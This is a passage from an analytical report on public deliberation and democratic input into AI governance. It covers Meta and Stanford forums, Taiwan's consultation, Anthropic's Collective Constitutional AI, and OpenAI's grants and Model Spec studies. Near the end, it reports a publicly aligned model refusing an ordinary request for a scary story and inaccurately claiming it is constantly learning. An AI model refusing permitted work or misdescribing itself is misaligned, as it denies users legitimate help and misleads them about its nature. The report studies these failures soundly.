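Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). After deliberating, between 78 percent (United States) and 88 percent (Spain) wanted chatbots to use a person's past conversations if that person knew about it and could delete them. Only 25 to 38 percent supported using them without telling the user. On average, participants in all four countries were slightly against letting people use chatbots for romantic relationships, even when the users knew they were talking to a machine.

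Based on figures from Gelauff and colleagues, the average participant in the weekend forum spent about two hours in small-group discussion, out of nearly four hours scheduled. By comparison, members of a Danish consensus conference took part for eight days.

### Subtracting the control group

To isolate the effect of the forum, Chang and colleagues calculated a difference in differences, which is the change among participants minus the change among controls over the same period:

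(participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Two of their average ratings show how this works.

| Proposal | Participants before | Participants after | Controls before | Controls after | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: use past conversations without telling the user | 5.11 | 4.15 | 5.14 | 4.77 | −0.60 |
| Germany: rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | 5.32 | 5.80 | 6.02 | 5.49 | +1.01 |

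American participants lowered their rating of the first proposal by 0.96 points, but the control group, which did not deliberate, also lowered its rating by 0.37. This may have been because of the news or because the first survey had made them think. Deliberation therefore accounts for only about 0.6 points of the drop.

With 36 proposals and four countries, there were 144 such comparisons. Thirty were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty. If deliberation had no effect, about seven of the 144 should still pass this test. So the forum changed some opinions, but in most comparisons any effect was too small to detect.

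The American results are the weakest. Participants' average answers changed significantly on 16 of the 36 questions, but only four changes remained significant after subtracting the control group's changes. This is partly because a comparison of two groups contains the sampling error of both, so small real effects can fail to reach significance. Even so, if the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce four or more significant results about one time in ten.

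The result on past conversations is more convincing because it recurs across countries. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, deliberation significantly reduced support for using past conversations secretly and increased support for using them when people could see and delete them. German opinion moved in the same directions, though not significantly.

One of the four American results also needs care, because the stated scale of 0 to 10 does not match the answers participants could choose. Asked whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot, they could answer "every time", "periodically", "at registration", "unnecessary" or "don't know". If these count as 1 to 5, the published percentages give an average of exactly 2.18, the reported starting figure. On a scale of 0 to 10, that figure would mean strong opposition to disclosure, but only 5.5 percent of the Americans had initially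 thought it unnecessary. The later rise to 2.33 means that they wanted less frequent reminders, not that their support for disclosure had grown.

### Who the figures describe

Chang and colleagues go too far in stating that the results apply to the general population of each country. YouGov's panel consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, and only a third of those interviewed were interested in the forum. The organisers weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this cannot correct for an unusual interest in AI. About 60 percent of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, which seems high for a product less than a year old.

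Only 39 percent of the people invited took part, whereas 74 percent of the controls completed the second survey. Even if the two groups were alike when the organisers divided them, they may have differed once most of the invited people had dropped out.

In Germany, participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before anyone had deliberated, when chance would produce about two. Subtracting each group's starting point removes a constant gap between them, but it does not help if the two groups would have changed differently even without deliberation. The German example in the table is the largest effect in that country, but more than half of it comes from the controls, who became less favourable to national sources without deliberating, and that part cannot safely be attributed to deliberation.

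The forum also encouraged people to try chatbots. Among American participants, the share who had used one rose from 60 to 71 percent between the surveys, so some opinions may have changed through use rather than discussion. Meta chose the four countries, all of which have many Meta users. The figures describe opinion in each of those countries, or at least among the more curious people there, rather than worldwide.

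### Later forums

Meta's next forum, in October 2024, used the method in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that roughly 1,000 people discussed AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks for a user. Participants favoured agents that remember past conversations, adapt to the user's culture and respond to emotional cues, especially with transparency and user control.

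Some opinions among American participants changed substantially at the November 2025 forum on AI glasses. Opposition to glasses that record without the wearer's involvement rose from 55 to 73 percent, and support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 63 to 80 percent. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had a control group but published only that group's opinions from before the forum, so readers cannot subtract the control group's change from the participants' change. In 2023, that subtraction removed 12 of the 16 significant changes among Americans.

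Percentages can also mislead, because support can rise while the average opinion stays the same. Support for glasses that ask permission before recording rose from 41 to 46 percent, but opposition also rose, from 29 to 33 percent, because far fewer people answered "don't know". The average rating stayed at 5.6.

Opinion also moved quickly between the forums, without any deliberation. In 2023, the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose from 50 percent before deliberation to 54 percent afterwards. In 2025 it rose from 38 to 47 percent, so the later group finished less positive than the earlier one had started. The comparison is rough because the samples were different, but a company should probably not rely on a forum's results for more than a year or two.

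In November 2025, Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part in a joint forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs its own public consultations on AI, helped check the briefing materials. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were happy to give agents low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them. The lab has announced a 2026 forum with more companies and a wider agenda.

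A software fault affected these 2025 events. Gelauff and colleagues disclose that from February 2025 to February 2026 the platform did not show quiet participants its prompts to speak, although it logged the prompts as shown. The lab's report on the glasses forum still says the platform nudged people to speak. The fault may not have changed many opinions, but Fishkin's argument depends on good conditions, and equal participation is one of them.

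### What the sponsors changed

After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to disclose more about how it uses the results, and the lab planned calls to tell past participants how the company had responded. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) sets out what participants wanted but names no product or policy that the company changed. On the glasses, Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* states that product teams receive briefings on the work. That is better than ignoring the work, but it doesn't show that the work changed any decision. The 2023 participants demanded that users know when a chatbot draws on their past conversations and be able to delete them. This would be easy to check, and Meta could report whether each product complies.

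Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said that the industry forum's findings "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". She may be right, but a company has little to change after a consultation that confirms its existing priorities.

The lab's own plans show a similar leaning. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* (2026) announced a July symposium for industry and experts on trust in AI and the obstacles to adopting it. This framing comes close to what Horst and Irwin found in European policy documents, which treated public scepticism as an obstacle. That is a good reason to publish the control group's results in full, though it does not show that the lab biased its polls.

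In autumn 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also ran a poll on Colorado's act on AI systems that make decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and healthcare. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. A random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the poll could give only a rough idea of opinion in Colorado.

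Colorado then rewrote the law. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), organisations that use these systems no longer have to complete a lengthy impact assessment or adopt a detailed risk policy. The state now relies on its existing discrimination laws instead of a special duty to avoid discrimination by algorithm. Future of Privacy Forum (2026) traces most of the revisions to a working group that wanted to reduce the obligations on business. The working group's audience was the bill's sponsor, whereas the lab had chosen the subject itself, much as the independent British panels had.

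### Taiwan

Taiwan's government sponsored a deliberation in March 2024, in which 468 people joined online groups on Stanford's platform to discuss AI regulation and the integrity of information. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, published the report. The programme included two hours of group discussion over two sessions, but the average participant spent about 75 minutes in the groups, according to Gelauff and colleagues.

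Unlike Stanford or a product team at Meta, a ministry can turn the results into rules. This makes Lafont's objection much harder to dismiss in Taiwan, where any such rules would bind about 23 million people who had not spent those 75 minutes listening to the arguments.

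## Using public input to set how AI models behave

Meta's forums and Taiwan's online groups produced figures that their sponsors could use or ignore. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used public input more directly by training a language model on rules that members of the public had written and voted on. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that uses the term "alignment assemblies" for any process that gathers public input on how AI should behave or be governed.

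### From statements to a constitution

Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution, a written list of principles. During training, the model writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". Training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. People who want a model to behave differently can therefore start by writing a different list, which is much easier than grading thousands of answers by hand.

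*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used public input to write a constitution, a set of principles for an AI model's behavior. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not also match them by race. Participants had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this rule had attracted more spam. The rule probably excluded a large share of the public, since only 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023.

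Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements but do not discuss them. The organisers wrote 21 statements to start the voting, and everyone had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing those that were repetitive, nonsensical or insulting, along with demands that a new constitution could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

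Software then sorted the participants by how they had voted. It placed each person on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and looked for clusters. It found two, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants the paper reports.)

### Support across both groups

The organisers did not simply take the most popular statements. They scored each one by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

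score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which documents the rule for Polis, suggests estimating the share of each group that agrees with a statement as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2), so a statement with no votes starts at one half. The statement's score is the product of these shares. Suppose two groups of 100 people vote on two statements. The first statement gets 90 agreements in one group and 50 in the other, so it scores 91/102 × 51/102 = 0.446. The second gets 68 in each group and scores 69/102 × 69/102 = 0.458. The second ranks higher, even though its average support is 68 percent and the first statement's is 70 percent.

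*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723. Since neither group's share can exceed 1, estimated agreement in each group must have been at least 72 percent, so group A could not have got a statement in alone. But the rule protects only the groups that the software finds. If a minority makes up a tenth of each group and unanimously opposes a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes easily. For privacy reasons, the organisers did not break the votes down by demographic group, so they could not tell whether this had happened.

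The rule also excludes statements on which the two groups disagreed. They disagreed about whether the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and about whether it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, so neither statement was included. Users will still ask about such conflicts, and the constitution offers the model little guidance on them.

Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the organisers took the top-scoring statements until they had 95 too. They merged overlapping statements and reworded the results as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished list has 75 principles.

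### Comparing two models

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution: one used the public list and the other used Anthropic's published list (the "standard" constitution). The lists shared roughly half of their ideas. The public list put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour to aim for than bad behaviour to avoid.

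The two models had almost the same abilities. The public model scored 72.3 percent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 72.4 percent for the standard model, and 85.6 percent on school mathematics, compared with 85.2 percent. On a test of social bias, whose questions invite stereotypes by leaving out necessary information, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but judged the standard model slightly more harmless, by 22 Elo points, which means they would prefer its answer about 53 percent of the time.

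The public model's answers to opinion-poll questions matched Americans' answers less closely than the standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to take a side. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which is different from one that shares their opinions.

The experiment is good evidence that public input need not make a model less capable. It is weaker evidence that public input reduces bias, because the experiment had only one model of each kind and the lists differed in form as well as content. Anthropic's list is repetitive (the word "harmless" appears six times), whereas the organisers had removed repetition from the public list.

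The developers also made many decisions themselves. They chose the country, screening questions, opening statements, moderation rules, scoring formula, cut-off, training prompts and tests. They merged and reworded the winning statements by hand, gave them all equal weight, and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Huang and colleagues are open about this and published the votes so that others could try different rules.

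Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for Claude, but according to its 2024 documentation for Claude 3, the experiment led to one new principle, on respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, chose ten outside teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024). *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these projects, which produced guidelines for how chatbots should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars.

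For each topic, 200 to 300 Americans read about the issue on the online platform Remesh, answered open questions and voted on some of one another's answers. Software estimated how they would have voted on the rest. The team ranked the answers by their support in the demographic group that liked each one least, and GPT-4 turned the top answers into 30 to 40 draft clauses. The organisers kept 7 to 15 of these. Experts revised the draft, a second group of people from the public commented on it, and about 1,000 more people voted on the final text. A full run took two weeks and cost around $10,000.

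Support was 75 percent for the medical guidelines, 78 percent for those on vaccines and 81 percent for those on wars, and it was at least 70 percent in every demographic group. The vaccine result is impressive because the topic divides Americans by party. However, the final voters saw only one text for each topic, and some clauses were easy to accept, such as one against producing misinformation about conflicts. OpenAI also reports that every session included a few people who thought it wrong to restrict a chatbot's answers at all. Ranking by demographic group does little for these people if they are a small minority in each group.

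OpenAI drew several lessons from the ten projects. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. A team in the Philippines had trouble transcribing discussions because speech-recognition software handled local languages badly. OpenAI then formed a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its own models.

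### Public input on the Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares it with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants did not read the Spec. For 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, each participant ranked four possible answers and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

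The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data. The model might have agreed with people fairly often even without the Spec. Running it again without the Spec would have shown how much the Spec contributed.

Researchers, and in some cases a model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They considered risks the study had not covered, such as whether a more permissive rule could enable large-scale manipulation. Such risks are a reasonable ground for overruling a survey, but OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

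It later released their reasons as a research dataset, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which contains around 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 prompts. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views. When they used the criteria to score new answers, the scores predicted the group's preferences better than an individual's. The scores matched the participants' combined ranking on about 75 percent of pairs, while an individual participant preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time.

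### Who decides in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both now collect the public's views but make the final decisions themselves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback among the usual reasons for a change, but staff from across the company approve the text. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) present it as a description of Anthropic's own intentions and thank outside reviewers for their feedback. An article in Lawfare left open whether outsiders would ever have real authority to amend the constitution.

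Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries during one week of December 2025, according to its *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* states that the company uses such research to change Claude's behaviour. The sample is large, but it includes only Claude users who accepted an invitation, so it provides little evidence about the views of people who avoid AI or are affected by other people's use of it.

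The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues are recurring online consultations that are not limited to one company's customers. Each includes roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries. Repeating them helps to track changes in opinion, which is useful if opinion shifts as often as OpenAI's grant teams reported. But most countries contribute only a few participants, so the results represent an international mix of internet users better than they represent any one nation.

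### Agents that deliberate for people

Every method so far needs people's time, which limits how many questions they can answer. In November 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google DeepMind, tested whether AI agents could deliberate for them. In the study, 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In the first, the participant joined a written discussion with four AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single model. Most participants preferred to take part themselves.

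Anthis and colleagues emphasise that agents closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single model and taking part, as measured by a questionnaire after each process. The agents closed only 58 percent of the gap when participants compared the three processes directly, and 40 percent on ratings given during the process. The participants never deliberated with other people, so the study cannot show how well agents would replace a citizens' jury.

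In 5,947 further deliberations, where AI also simulated the people, the final budget came closer to a person's wishes if that person's agent was told to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later or were built on Claude also had more influence. An organiser would probably have to limit message length and give everyone the same model to keep people with better tools and more aggressive instructions from getting more than their share.

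### Whom to align a model to

A company could align a model to its users, who know the product best, but some users want help with fraud. It could align the model to a nation, which has laws and elections, though people in other countries will also use it. Aligning it to everyone affected seems fairest, but nobody has a list of those people to sample from.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that we should look for principles that people with different values could accept as fair, instead of trying to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. People may accept a result they dislike if the process gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. Huang and colleagues offer their method as one such process, because every participant had an equal chance to write and vote. However, giving everyone an equal vote doesn't settle how the votes should be counted. Suppose a population has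 700 people in group A and 300 in group B, and they vote on three statements.

| Statement | Group A | Group B | Overall support | Product of the two shares | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 50% | **78%** | 0.45 | 50% |
| Y | 68% | 68% | 68% | 0.46 | **68%** |
| Z | 55% | 95% | 67% | **0.52** | 55% |

X wins on overall support, Z wins under the Polis rule that Huang and colleagues used, and Y wins under the rule that Konya and colleagues used. The winner also depends on the population sampled. If the organisers sampled a country where group A had 300 people and group B had 700, X would have 62 percent support overall and Z would have 83 percent, so Z would win on overall support too.

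Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, explain why the two group rules disagree. For a given level of overall support, multiplying the shares favours a statement whose supporters come in equal numbers from each group, which gives members of the smaller group more weight, while the lowest-share rule favours equal percentages of support from each group. To avoid relying on a single division into groups, they propose scoring each statement against every division created by votes on the other statements and averaging the scores. This would help minorities that a single division misses, provided some statement separates them from everyone else. Organisers could also report which principles pass under several rules, since those depend least on the choice of formula.

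### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that many uses of AI do not involve the kind of power that needs democratic approval, and that legislatures and regulators already exist to govern the rest. He adds that participation takes time and money, which can itself create injustice, and that the public may overlook moral problems. He would prefer to make the existing agencies that carry out policy more democratic.

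His first argument works well for a program that schedules deliveries, but less well for a general-purpose chatbot, whose default settings shape what very many people read about politics and health. Existing institutions do not fully cover this either. Legislatures rarely decide how a chatbot should discuss abortion, and many people would object if they did, so company staff decide. Konya and colleagues showed that cost is less of a problem than it was, although their process is cheap partly because participants do much less than they would in a citizens' assembly. To guard against moral oversights, a company can check the public's proposals against basic rights, as Konya and colleagues did when they used GPT-4 to compare their guidelines with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found no conflicts.

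Himmelreich's argument is stronger if companies offer consultation as a substitute for regulation. Huang and colleagues worry that their method could distract from the need for public input into how companies are run. Consultation also does little to democratise AI if the company still makes the final decision.

### Making a model follow its principles

Even after a perfectly fair choice of principles, developers still have to train a model that follows them. The public constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary". When Huang and colleagues asked the public model for a very scary story about death, it declined, while the standard model wrote one. The people who voted for that principle probably did not mean to ban horror stories, but they never saw examples of how their principles would affect a model's responses.

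Another principle favours answers that show learning from mistakes. When the models were asked whether they could learn new things, the public model's answer was that it was constantly learning and improving, while the standard model's answer was that training had fixed its knowledge. The public constitution also includes a principle of truthfulness, and these answers suggest that one principle can undermine another.

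Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow a specific principle. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests meant to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible, and the company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully comply. Training can lag behind changes to the text or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it cannot cover every situation.

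A participant who dislikes a model's answer cannot easily tell whether the principle or the training was at fault. Organisers could show people sample answers before they vote, then publish how the finished model performs on each principle they chose.
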